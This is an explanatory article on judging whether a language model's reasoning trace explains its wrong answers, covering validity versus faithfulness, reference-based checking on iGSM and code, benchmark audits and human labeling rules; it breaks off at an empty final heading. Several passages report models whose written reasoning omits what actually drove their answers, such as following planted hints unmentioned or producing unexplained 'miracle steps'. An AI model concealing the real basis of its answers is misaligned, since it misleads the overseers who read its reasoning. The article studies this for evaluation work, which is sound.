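# Judging whether a model's written reasoning explains its failures

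## What it takes for a reasoning trace to explain a failure

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a chain of thought as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". People who check a trace divide it into sentences, lines or paragraphs and judge each one separately as a step.

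Suppose a model is told that twelve boxes hold 8 pens each, 15 of the pens are faulty, and the rest go into bags of 9. The model is asked how many full bags there are and answers 7. The correct answer is 9, and a sound trace would be 12 × 8 = 96, then 96 − 15 = 81, then 81 ÷ 9 = 9. The wrong answer alone isn't enough to identify the error. The model may have misread the number of boxes, made a mistake in the subtraction, or guessed. Whether its trace can explain the 7 depends on several separate conditions, and a trace may meet some of them but not others.

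### Why models write traces and why people read them

At first, people had to prompt models for traces. Wei and colleagues placed eight worked examples, each with its reasoning written out, before the question. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, this more than doubled the performance of the largest GPT and PaLM models. To help these models, the reasoning had to have content and come before the answer. A model that wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning did about as well as one that wrote no trace, and so did a model that wrote its reasoning after the answer.

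There is a theoretical reason to expect this. A model produces each token (a word or part of a word) in one pass through its network, which allows only a limited number of sequential operations. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, describe reasoning as a search whose length depends on the problem, which a fixed number of operations cannot cover. By writing down a partial result, the model can build on it in later passes for as long as the problem requires.

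Current reasoning models write long traces without such examples because their developers trained them to. The published recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, rewards a correct answer in the right format, whatever the trace contains, as Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026). This kind of training favors traces that help the model reach correct answers, but it doesn't require the traces to be correct derivations, let alone accurate accounts of what happened inside the network.

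People still have some reason to read reasoning traces after a wrong answer. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a benchmark score is of little use for debugging, since very different processes can yield the same answer, and that outside researchers often have no access to a model's weights or internal activations. Wei and colleagues had already called the trace an "interpretable window" that could help find where the reasoning went wrong, though they added that a full account of the model's computations remained an open question.

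Papers that use traces this way have not always included the caveat. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues had the model GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought, dating from April 2024 to June 2025, by how much each relied on traces to show how a model works. The central claims of 217 depended on traces for this, though the count is an estimate because GPT-4o worked from excerpts. Most of the 217 used traces as a component of their method, a category that includes diagnosing a model's errors by reading its trace. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), which tests models on sentences with complicated syntax, makes such a diagnosis. In one trace, Google's Gemini picks the verb phrase that makes more sense over the one that the grammar requires, and the paper concludes that the models' reasoning "explicitly prioritizes meaning over structure".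 That conclusion may well be true, but it moves from what a trace contains to why a model failed, and the trace cannot justify that step.

### Right answers, valid traces and faithful traces

Whether the final answer is right, whether the trace is valid, and whether the trace is faithful are separate questions. A trace is valid if every step is true or follows from what came before, and the steps lead to the stated answer. It is faithful if it describes what actually determined the model's answer.

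Three traces for the pen problem show that these questions are separate. In Trace A, the model gets 96 pens, writes 96 − 15 = 71, and answers 7. In Trace B, it writes 12 × 8 = 98, subtracts 15 to get 83, and answers 9, because 83 pens fill nine bags with two left over. In Trace C, it correctly gets 96 pens, then 81, then nine bags, but answers 8. Leaving faithfulness aside for now, the traces fit into a two-by-two table.

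| | Valid trace | Invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 96, 81, nine bags; answer 9 | Trace B: wrong product, answer 9 |
| **Wrong answer** | Trace C, if one judges only its steps | Trace A: wrong subtraction, answer 7 |

Under the full definition, a valid trace has true steps that lead to its stated answer, so the cell for valid traces with wrong answers should be empty for any well-posed problem. Trace C ends up there because many checkers examine only the steps. Anyone who also checks whether "nine bags" leads to 8 will call the trace invalid. *TRACE* (2026) scores the argumentative structure of traces. Its high-scoring failures include this case, which it describes as correct reasoning followed by the wrong choice, and well-structured reasoning about a question the model misunderstood.

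In practice, the validity of a trace and the correctness of the answer do not always match. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) studies models trained to write out a search through a maze before giving a path. It finds that some valid searches are followed by wrong paths, and some invalid searches by right ones. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models to answer questions about a text with a two-step trace that classifies the question and retrieves the relevant fact. A program could check both steps. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems. Because the trace is so short, the model can still go wrong after the last checked step.

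Puduppully and colleagues counted exactly how many right answers came with invalid traces. They used iGSM, a set of synthetic grade-school problems whose generator records every quantity a solution needs, so a program can check each step. They trained a small model (124 million parameters) only on valid traces, for problems of up to 15 operations. On 4,096 new problems with 15 operations, it gave 4,047 right answers, 20 of them with an invalid trace. On problems with 23 operations, it gave 2,376 right answers, 750 of them (31.6%) with an invalid trace. The checker attributed none of the 750 to an arithmetic error like the one in trace B. In about half, a step used the wrong quantities, and most of the others did not parse. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from so small a model to frontier systems, and the percentages surely differ there. But even in those systems, a right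 answer does not guarantee a valid trace, even if every trace in training was valid.

A faulty trace can still reach the correct answer in several ways. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts them by hand for a version of Qwen3-4B. In some traces, including Trace B, the error does not affect the answer. For example, a model may find x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value. In others, an unsound method happens to give the right number. In the "miracle steps" of the title, the correct expression appears with no derivation after a run of disconnected or invalid steps, so it must have come from somewhere other than the written steps.

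Faithfulness has to be judged separately, because a trace's position in the table does not determine whether it is faithful. Trace A is faithful if the model really did arrive at 71 and divide it by 9. It is then invalid but faithful, because it accurately records a mistake. The same trace is unfaithful if the model reached 7 in some other way and the text merely fits that answer. The grading instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) allow a trace with wrong steps to count as faithful when it represents flawed but genuine reasoning. A trace with no errors can also be unfaithful. For example, a model that had memorized the pen problem could recall the answer 9 and write three correct lines that played no part in producing it.

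*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent association between a numerical measure of unfaithfulness and the correctness of answers across datasets and models. Puduppully and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, but they produced an extreme case of traces that cannot be the derivations of their answers by training a model on traces taken from unrelated problems. The model answered 82% of problems within its training range correctly, though every trace it wrote was about the quantities in some other problem. A model trained to answer without a trace scored 87.6%.

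### Four conditions for an explanation

A trace explains a failure when four things hold:

1. The trace contains an error.
2. A reader can locate the error.
3. The error led to the wrong answer.
4. No unwritten cause did the work.

A reader with a calculator can find an error in trace A. Errors are harder to find in longer traces. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants described long traces as repetitive and poorly structured, and they struggled to connect premises to conclusions where the model corrected itself or branched. A reader who follows the algebra without going back to the question would also miss some errors. Of the 750 invalid traces from the hardest iGSM problems, 384 passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only when the program compared them with the problem.

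Reading a trace cannot establish whether an error in it led to the wrong answer. In trace A, the subtraction error is a plausible cause, because 71 ÷ 9 is a little under 8, so the answer of seven full bags follows from 71. Nwadike and colleagues describe the obvious test, which is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes as it should. If we replace 71 with 81, the model should answer 9. If it still answers 7, the subtraction error had little to do with the failure, even though every reader would mark it.

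Trace B shows why this test is necessary. Its error is as plain as the one in trace A, but there is no failure for it to explain. Any total from 96 to 104 pens gives nine full bags once the faulty pens are removed, so a product that is too large by 2, or even by 8, doesn't change the number of bags. A product that is too small by 1 would leave 80 pens, which fill only eight bags. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Correctly identifying a wrong step also doesn't show that later steps relied on it. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that computes the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 in the next step without comment, which they call silent error correction.

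The condition on unwritten causes differs from the one before it because a written error can lead to a wrong answer while the trace omits the main cause. Suppose the prompt for trace A had contained a remark that the answer was probably 7. The model might then produce 71 because 71 leads to 7. Correcting the subtraction might well change the answer, but "the model cannot subtract" would be the wrong diagnosis. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a related problem. In faithful reasoning, everything in the prompt that bears on the answer passes through the trace, whereas in unfaithful reasoning some of it can also affect the answer directly. A planted remark could do either, by changing the written steps or by influencing the answer without them. Barez and colleagues review experiments in which models sometimes followed such remarks without mentioning them.

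Trace C fails at the start. Its steps contain no error, so a reader can mark only the gap between "nine bags" and the answer, 8. That gap shows where the written reasoning stops accounting for the answer, but the trace does not contain the reason the model wrote 8.

Barez and colleagues set out requirements for a faithful trace that overlap with these conditions. The steps must be causally relevant, so that altering them can alter the conclusion, and the conclusion must depend on them. Both requirements bear on whether the error led to the wrong answer. The trace must also be complete, meaning that it includes every critical cause, which is close to requiring that no unwritten cause produced the wrong answer. They also require soundness, or correct reasoning, but loosen this requirement because a model can itself reason incorrectly. The study of failures needs the looser version, because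 if only sound traces could be faithful, no trace could accurately record a mistake.

A trace that doesn't explain a failure may still warn of it. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compares failed and successful traces on logic puzzles that ask whether a set of clauses can all be true together. On puzzles that had a solution, failed traces often began checking clauses earlier, returned to similar operations more often and finished sooner than successful ones. Patterns like these made it possible to flag many failures before the final answer appeared. The paper presents the patterns only as behavioral evidence. Such evidence can be good even if the patterns don't cause the failures and the trace doesn't record the model's internal computation.

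### Where these questions sit in the evaluation of traces

Checking traces for the causes of failure is part of a larger field in which researchers also build evaluators to train models or to pick the best of several answers. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) survey that field in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* and sort its criteria into factuality, validity, coherence and utility. A step is factual if it agrees with the question and with reliable sources, so a step that gives 16 faulty pens in the pen problem is not factual. A step is valid if it has no logical errors, so 96 − 15 = 71 is invalid. A step is coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it needs, so subtracting 42 pens without explaining where the 42 came from is incoherent. A step has utility if it contributes to getting the right answer, so the remark that twelve boxes make a dozen has none, although it is true.

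Finding an error in a trace mainly involves checking factuality and validity, and to a lesser degree coherence, where human judges disagree about which steps a writer may leave out. A "valid trace" in the two-by-two table must therefore meet more than the survey's validity criterion, which applies to single steps. Utility is the criterion closest to measuring whether an error harmed the result. Evaluators often estimate it by sampling continuations from a given step and counting how many reach the right answer. The incorrect product in trace B could score well by that measure, because 98 pens still lead to nine bags. Lee and Hockenmaier attribute most of the disagreement between validity and utility to such steps, which are wrong but lead to the correct answer.

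They mention that such steps are also called "unfaithful reasoning". The label can confuse readers, because trace B would be faithful if the model relied on the false product exactly as written. None of the four qualities measures what determined the answer. Even utility, estimated from fresh continuations, measures only what tends to happen after a step, and the failed run may have gone wrong for a different reason.

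## Checking a trace against a reference solution

The most direct way to find an error in a trace is to compare it with a solution known or believed to be correct. In the pen problem, for example, comparing the trace with a reference shows that 96 − 15 = 71 should be 96 − 15 = 81. How well this works depends on where the reference comes from and how the two are compared.

### Where reference solutions come from

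Many references are human-written solutions. GSM8K pairs each of its roughly 8,500 word problems with a solution in ordinary language. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, supplies a final answer to each question and usually a rationale explaining how to reach it. People can write solutions for any subject, but a written solution normally follows one route, skips steps its author found obvious, and may be wrong.

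A program can also generate a problem together with its solution. PrOntoQA (Saparov and He, 2023), an early example in logic, generates short deduction puzzles along with their proofs. iGSM does the same for grade-school arithmetic. Its generator also records how the quantities depend on one another, so a checker doesn't have to rely on one particular wording of the solution.

When the task is to predict a computer program's output, running the program gives the true output and can also give the value of every variable along the way, so no one needs to write a solution.

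### Scoring similarity to the reference

A program can't easily check steps in ordinary prose, but it can measure how much they resemble the steps of a reference. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed a set of scores that includes several of this kind. A neural network turns each step into a vector, so that steps with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The alignment of a step *h* with a reference *r* is

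align(*h*, *r*) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(*h*, *r*ⱼ)] / 2,

where *r*ⱼ runs over the steps of the reference and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A step that points in exactly the same direction as some reference step gets a 1.

The "reasoning alignment" score averages this value over all the steps of the trace. The "redundancy" score takes the lowest value instead, so it drops when any step has no counterpart in the reference. For the "missing step" score, the program looks in the trace for the closest match to each reference step and reports the worst of these matches.

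These definitions penalize a valid solution that uses a different method from the reference. Suppose a model solves the pen problem without subtracting 15 from 96. It writes that 96 pens fill ten bags with 6 left over, that the 15 faulty pens fill one bag with 6 left over, and that the difference is exactly nine bags. Every step is true, but none closely matches 96 − 15 = 81, which lowers the missing-step score. The reference also has no step like the one that sorts faulty pens into bags, which lowers the redundancy score. By contrast, the false step 96 − 15 = 71 differs from the reference step by only one digit.

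Whether that digit affects the scores depends on the network. Golovneva and colleagues tested this on ASDIV, a set of one-step arithmetic problems, by corrupting some of the equations and measuring how well the scores separated corrupted from intact ones. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect separation. Their alignment scores reached 0.88 with a network they had trained on corrupted solutions, but only 0.20 and 0.52 with two networks they had not trained this way. That test compared steps with the problem text, since most ROSCOE scores need no reference, but the weakness is in the vectors, so it also affects comparisons with a reference solution. The scores also need new cutoffs for each dataset, because a cutoff that catches repeated steps in one would flag almost every trace in another, including sound ones.

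Even when the answer is a single formula, a grader can mark it wrong because it is written differently from the reference. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the tension in a rope, taken from the benchmark PHYBench, whose grader measures the edit distance between two expressions. The reference answer was √6*P*/18. GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6), which is the same quantity, and received a score of zero.

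### Checking each step against a dependency graph

Rule-based checks avoid this problem by ignoring the wording. Lee and Hockenmaier explain that these checks work when a graph can represent the solution. A program can then test whether each step starts from the right items, relates them correctly and comes in a possible order. They add that the method may not extend to commonsense questions or to mathematics beyond arithmetic word problems, which have no straightforward graph.

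iGSM problems do have one. Puduppully and colleagues explain the check with a problem about manatees, which in plainer words reads:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is a part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee.
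- How many organs does each salt marsh have?

All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is the remainder after division by 23, a number from 0 to 22. For example, 21 + 18 is 39, which becomes 16.

The dependency graph records which quantities are needed to compute each of the others. The following table shows the graph for this problem, with quantities labeled by the letters used in the reference trace.

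| Quantity | Depends on | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee (*w*) | given | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh (*A*) | *w* | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee (*Q*) | *A* | 21 |
| Organs per manatee (*m*) | *Q*, *w* | 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16 |
| Organs per marsh (*z*) | *A*, *m* | 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14 |

The answer is 14. The problem mentions the last two quantities only in its question, so a solver has to work out that a manatee's organs are its ilea plus its salivary glands. The walruses are irrelevant. Each of the five quantities takes one operation here, and iGSM measures difficulty by the number of operations.

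The checker first parses the trace, which has to follow a fixed format. It then applies four checks:

1. Every name that a step uses must have a definition earlier in the trace.
2. Each step must use exactly the inputs that the graph prescribes.
3. The arithmetic must be right modulo 23.
4. The trace must end by defining the quantity in the question.

A trace that passes all four counts as valid. The checker compares the final answer with the true one separately.

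If a model wrote 21 × 16 = 15, the trace would fail the arithmetic check. A subtler error would be to compute the organs per manatee as *A* + *w* instead of *Q* + *w*. *A* and *Q* are both 21, so the sum is still 16 and the answer is still 14. But the step adds the manatees in a marsh to the ilea in a manatee, which makes no sense as a count of organs. The trace fails the second check because the step uses the wrong inputs, an error that checking only the arithmetic would miss.

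The checker can miss errors because it doesn't check how a step combines its inputs. In one trace, the model had to multiply the number of each kind of animal in an enclosure by the number of bones in that animal, then add the products. It used the right six numbers but multiplied the number of lizards by the crocodile's bone count and the number of crocodiles by the lizard's. The trace passed every check even though the model answered 22 instead of 20.

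### What the iGSM check found

Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on harder ones. The table gives results on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty. Only the column on invalid traces is about the validity of the reasoning. The other columns give the share of right answers for models trained in different ways.

| Operations | Trained on valid traces | Of those right answers, invalid trace | First 10% shuffled | First 30% shuffled | Swapped traces | No trace |
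|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 98.5% | 74.9% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 83.9% | 43.5% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% | 78.5% | 37.3% | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% | 69.6% | 31.2% | 16.8% | 16.9% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 60.1% | 27.8% | 17.4% | 17.7% |

As the problems get harder, right answers become rarer and a growing share of them have an invalid trace. At 23 operations, that share is fairly stable across training runs. A second model trained the same way got ten percentage points fewer answers right, but almost the same share of its right answers had an invalid trace. Training for twice as long lowered the share only to about 29%.

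At 23 operations, 1,611 of the 1,720 wrong answers (94%) came with an invalid trace. That is about three times the rate among correct answers, so an invalid trace is a useful warning sign. But almost a third of the correct answers had one too, so finding a bad step in a failed trace isn't enough to show that the step caused the wrong answer.

Puduppully and colleagues also examined how traces with bad steps still reached right answers. At 23 operations, 377 right answers came from traces in which a step used the wrong inputs. In 234 of these, the wrong inputs still gave the right value, as with *A* and *Q* above. In 119, the step gave a wrong value, but a later step multiplied it by zero. In another 20, the wrong value fed into the answer without changing it. For example, one trace counted 15 animals in a park instead of 6, but the answer depended only on the difference between that total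 and another that was always 5 larger, so the mistake canceled out. In the remaining four, no later step used the wrong value.

iGSM probably makes such escapes easier than ordinary arithmetic does. With only 23 possible values, two quantities often coincide, and a single zero can wipe out an earlier mistake. The strict format also counts against the model. In one of the traces that failed to parse, the model had defined a lowercase *u* and later wrote a capital *U*, which a human reader might forgive as a slip. The 31.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often right answers hide bad reasoning elsewhere.

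The models trained on damaged traces help answer a different question, whether a trace has to be valid to be useful. To make the shuffled traces, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled all the tokens in the opening sentences into one unreadable block and left the rest intact. The models learned to write such blocks, so none of their traces passed the checker. Yet the model trained on traces with 10% of their sentences shuffled did as well as the one trained on valid traces. With 30% shuffled, accuracy at 15 operations was still three times that of a model that wrote no trace. The shuffled traces still contained all the numbers and names, and apparently the model could use them.

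Swapped traces, which come from unrelated problems, gave no such advantage. Asked how many bones a shark has, one model wrote three lines about canned peas, canned broth and chicken wings, all equal to zero, and then correctly answered 11. Models trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. Beyond the training range, they did little better than a program that always answers zero, which would be right about 15% of the time because zero is such a common answer. So a model can solve short problems without help from the content of its trace, but on long problems the content matters, even when it isn't a valid derivation.

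When a trace computes only the quantities a question needs, this may reflect the training examples and the way the questions are posed. Earlier work on iGSM had observed such traces and taken them as a sign that models plan ahead. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, needed or not. At 15 operations, only 40% of its traces were free of unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on minimal traces. They also changed which quantity a problem asked about while leaving the rest of its text unchanged, and the model trained on minimal traces sometimes computed quantities that only the original question required. Likewise, a failed trace full of irrelevant calculations need not mean that the model was unable to tell what was relevant.

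Besides noting that their models are small, Puduppully and colleagues caution that, in all these results, an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful computation inside the network.

### Comparing a trace with a program's execution

Code offers exact references for much larger models. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, asked four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet) to predict the output of 427 Python programs from two coding benchmarks. Each program came with five regular inputs, five edge cases such as empty or very long lists, and two inputs that the models should have recognized as invalid, for a total of 5,124 predictions per model. Success rates ranged from about 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the kind of input.

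Running the programs showed which predictions were wrong, but people had to find the errors in the traces. Three of the researchers independently read each failed trace and marked the statement in the program where the reasoning first departed from what the program does. Three others reviewed the labels, and the group resolved disagreements by discussion. More than half of the departures occurred at basic statements, such as assignments and simple arithmetic, and many of the others occurred at loops and conditions.

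The researchers also sorted the failures by what went wrong in the trace as a whole. The counts below sum the paper's figures for all four models on regular and edge-case inputs, and cover 1,400 failures.

| Category | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) comes out as 9 instead of 8 |
| Indexing | 127 | A loop that never runs is read as counting from −11 to −1 |
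| Misreported output | 116 | The model reaches "aaayyyaba" and reports "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipped statements | 113 | Updates to a value inside a loop are left out |
| Missing verification | 99 | The model takes 2,639 for a prime, though it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
| Misread input | 97 | The model gets the length of a string wrong |
| Control flow | 89 | The model misjudges whether a loop should continue |
| Built-in functions | 55 | The model gives the wrong result for a hash function |
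| Hallucination | 34 | After the 28th term, large numbers are invented |

Nearly half of the failures are computation errors. The paper's summary ranks control flow second, but control flow is seventh by the paper's own counts. The 116 cases of misreported output resemble the pen trace, where the reasoning reached nine bags but the final answer was 8.

Abdollahi and colleagues assumed that a wrong output reflects a flaw in the trace, since the model derives its output from the trace. They tested part of this on a sample of 439 computation errors. For each, they calculated the correct value, gave the model the sound part of its trace together with that value, and asked it to finish. This corrected 258 of the failures, which the paper reports as 58%. The miscalculation probably caused these failures, but some of the answers might have come out right on any second attempt, and the test doesn't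 separate the two explanations. The other 181 answers were still wrong, sometimes because the model didn't use the corrected value properly and sometimes because it then made a different mistake.

### When the reference is wrong

Running a program gives a reliable reference as long as the program and input are the right ones. People's solutions are less reliable, especially for questions that few people can answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, chosen because they require several steps of reasoning. The reference answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible.

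Other questions in the set had more than one defensible answer. One involved Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of load cycles it survives, and required a value for the maximum number of cycles. The reference solution used 10⁷, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice. A model that used 10⁶ would be marked wrong even if its reasoning was sound. Yeadon and colleagues dropped questions like this one and used corrected answers for 14 of the 79 they kept. Otherwise, any checker that relied on the reference could have repeated its errors. Language models often do this checking, and they tend to accept the answer they are given.

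In a larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in the benchmark. Of these, 668 passed unchanged. The auditors revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, often because they lacked the expertise to settle them. Among the questions that did not pass, invalid rationales outnumbered valid ones. In mathematics, for example, 37% of these questions had a wrong answer and 66% had an invalid rationale. Standard scoring uses only the final answer, so a faulty rationale doesn't affect a model's score, but it becomes a problem when someone uses it to judge the steps of a trace. Many invalid rationales merely leave out steps, but even a gap can make a sound step in a trace look unsupported.

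One example concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. The task was to find the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. A token is accepted with probability min(1, *P*_target/*P*_draft), and if the two models are identical the ratio is 1, so every token is accepted. According to the original reference rationale, the rate must be below 1 because graphics processors introduce small numerical differences. That may happen on real hardware, but the question was about the algorithm. Given a trace with the correct derivation, a checker who trusted the reference would have marked the correct step as the first error.

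The tested models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions whose text or answer the auditors revised. Some of that gain may come from how the auditors found the errors. They had several frontier models attempt each question and used disagreement with the reference as one sign of an error, which makes it easier to catch errors that lower models' scores than errors that raise them. But human experts made the final decisions.

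The audit by Ansari and colleagues raises a similar issue. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after experts reviewed them, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. Those scores correspond to about 96 and 91 correct answers, so the rise comes from removing questions, not from crediting answers that had been marked wrong. To save effort, the experts had examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol in a separate set of runs had been marked wrong, so they would have missed flawed questions on which at least one of those attempts had been marked correct.

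This selection matters less for explaining failures, because failures are what the experts examined. On three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, they reviewed 152 cases in which GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. They attributed 148 to a defective question, a wrong reference or a grader that rejected a correct answer, and only four to the model's own errors. In those 148 cases, the trace would have been the wrong place to look for the cause of the failure.

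## How human raters label a trace, and how far they agree

For most questions, no program can check the steps of a trace, and often there is no full solution to compare them with, so a person has to read the trace and mark where the reasoning went wrong. Researchers call these readers raters or annotators, and also use their marks as the standard for testing automatic checkers. The marks depend on rules that the researchers set beforehand. Two careful raters will label the same trace differently under different rules, and they may disagree even under the same rules.

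Before rating starts, researchers decide how to divide a trace, which labels raters may give, and whether raters continue after the first error. They also choose the raters and decide how to settle disagreements.

### Splitting the trace into steps

Trace A from the pen problem, which ends in the wrong answer 7, divides easily because each line does one thing:

1. Twelve boxes of 8 pens make 96 pens.
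2. 96 − 15 = 71, so 71 pens are good.
3. 71 ÷ 9 = 7, with 8 pens left over.
4. The answer is 7.

If steps 2 and 3 were one step, a rater could mark it wrong, but the mark wouldn't show whether the error was in the subtraction or the division.

Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve the 79 physics questions kept from Humanity's Last Exam, which gave 237 traces. The models numbered their own steps, with one logical operation per step. They wrote these solutions for a reader, so the traces may be tidier than the text a model produces while still searching for an answer.

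Long traces are harder to divide. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built a dataset called DeltaBench from 1,236 traces by reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, averaging 4,418 tokens each. Splitting the traces at every blank line produced too many pieces for raters to judge, many of which contributed little, so GPT-4 grouped the pieces into sections that each cover one subtask, such as analyzing the problem or checking a result. A trace has 16 sections on average and at most 53. A section can contain several claims, so a rater who finds an error in a section also records the step where it first occurs.

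The boundaries between steps are even less obvious in reasoning about sound recordings. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected traces in which models answer questions about speech, music and other sounds, and used DeepSeek V3.2 to split them into steps. They instructed it to aim for 5 to 12 steps in most traces, avoid very short steps, and copy the original text exactly. Exact copying is a sensible precaution because a model that rewords a step could remove an error or add one.

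### Choosing the labels

The simplest label records only whether a step is correct. PRM800K, released by Lightman and colleagues in 2023, is an early collection of step labels for mathematics, made to train process reward models, which score each step of a trace. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) followed PRM800K's step-by-step procedure to create BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 traces by Google's PaLM 2. Human raters marked each step as correct or incorrect in 300 traces for each of four tasks: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, and arithmetic with several operations. A program did most of the labeling for a fifth task, closing brackets in the right order, because those traces varied so little in wording.

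A yes-or-no label gives no information about the kind of error or about how much a step contributed. For *ROSCOE*, Golovneva and colleagues had people rate whole chains as well as single steps, which makes room for faults that no single step contains. He and colleagues kept to parts of the trace but gave each section four tags:

- **Strategy shift:** whether the section introduces a new method.
- **Usefulness:** whether the reasoning helps lead to the right answer.
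- **Correctness:** whether the section contains an error. If it does, the rater also explains the error and writes a correction.
- **Reflection:** whether the model reconsiders its earlier work, and whether it does so correctly.

Usefulness and correctness have to be separate tags because a section can have one without the other. For example, a section is correct but useless when a model works out how many bags the pens would fill if none were faulty, then never uses the number.

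*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) asks raters whether a step is faithful to the documents supplied with the question. A step passes if the documents support every claim it introduces, either directly or through a valid deduction. This differs from the faithfulness discussed so far, which is whether a trace reports what determined the model's answer. Suppose a model misreads a date in a document and bases its answer on the misreading. A step that states the wrong date is an accurate record of the model's reasoning, but it is unfaithful to the document.

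Raters in this study also named the kind of error. To develop the categories, Pham and colleagues had a model criticize traces without a preset list, grouped its comments on more than 30,000 faulty steps by similarity, and merged the resulting 138 groups into eight categories. Four apply to questions that require finding and linking facts, and include attaching a fact to the wrong person and overlooking evidence that is present. The other four apply to deduction, and include reversing a conditional and drawing a conclusion stronger than the premises allow.

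Yeadon and colleagues had raters label whether each trace's final answer is right and which numbered step, if any, is the first false one. Raters treated these as independent questions, so they could record a right answer with an error in the reasoning, or a wrong answer with no error they could clearly locate, as in Trace C, where the steps are sound but the answer doesn't match them.

Raters need rules even for the answer label. They accepted any algebraically equivalent form, which avoids the grading failure in the rope-tension example. They rejected matches that depended on excessive rounding, so an answer of 0.18 doesn't automatically match a reference of 0.175.

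### Stopping at the first error

The first error is the earliest step in which the model asserts something false or makes an invalid inference. In BIG-Bench Mistake, raters stop there and leave the remaining steps unlabeled. Tyen and colleagues adopted this rule because a later step can follow logically from an earlier mistake. In step 3 of Trace A, for example, the division is correct (71 ÷ 9 is 7 with 8 left over), but there aren't 71 good pens. A rater who stops at the error in step 2 doesn't have to decide whether step 3 is correct.

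Under this rule, if the model had also put the pens into bags of 8 in step 3, the labels wouldn't record that second, independent mistake. He et al. wanted to test whether models can find every error in a long trace, so their raters tagged all the sections.

Raters who continue past the first error need a rule for steps that build on it. Zhao and colleagues count a later step as incorrect if it introduces a new error, or if it takes an earlier error as fact and uses it to advance the argument. A step that only restates or organizes what came before still counts as correct, as long as it doesn't strengthen the false conclusion. A step that is incorrect because it builds on an earlier error is given the same error type. If a trace wrongly claims that a dog barks in the recording, and a later step picks an answer because of the bark, raters label the later step as a mistake about which sounds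 are present, even though it looks like a mistake of inference.

The following table applies three sets of rules to Trace A.

| Step | Tyen and colleagues | Yeadon and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96 | Correct | No error | Correct |
| 96 − 15 = 71 | Incorrect | First false step | Incorrect |
| 71 ÷ 9 = 7, 8 left over | No label | No label | Incorrect, builds on 71 |
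| The answer is 7 | No label | Final answer wrong | Incorrect, builds on 71 |

The model made a single mistake, but under one set of rules raters mark three steps as incorrect. Counts of faulty steps from different datasets are therefore comparable only if the datasets treat inherited errors the same way. In the audio traces, for instance, 41% of all steps are labeled as errors, including steps whose only error was inherited from an earlier step.

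Yeadon and colleagues asked their raters to mark the first error in a solution, which can differ from the decisive error, the step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In one example they gave the raters, a problem states that an object falls from height *R*, but step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2*R*, and the solution uses 2*R* from then on. Step 7 separately uses a wrong displacement, which determines the numerical answer. The raters had to mark step 2. Yeadon and colleagues chose the first error because they considered judgments about a step's effect on the answer less reliable. Their labels therefore show where the written argument first becomes unsound, without explaining why the answer is wrong.

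### Hard cases

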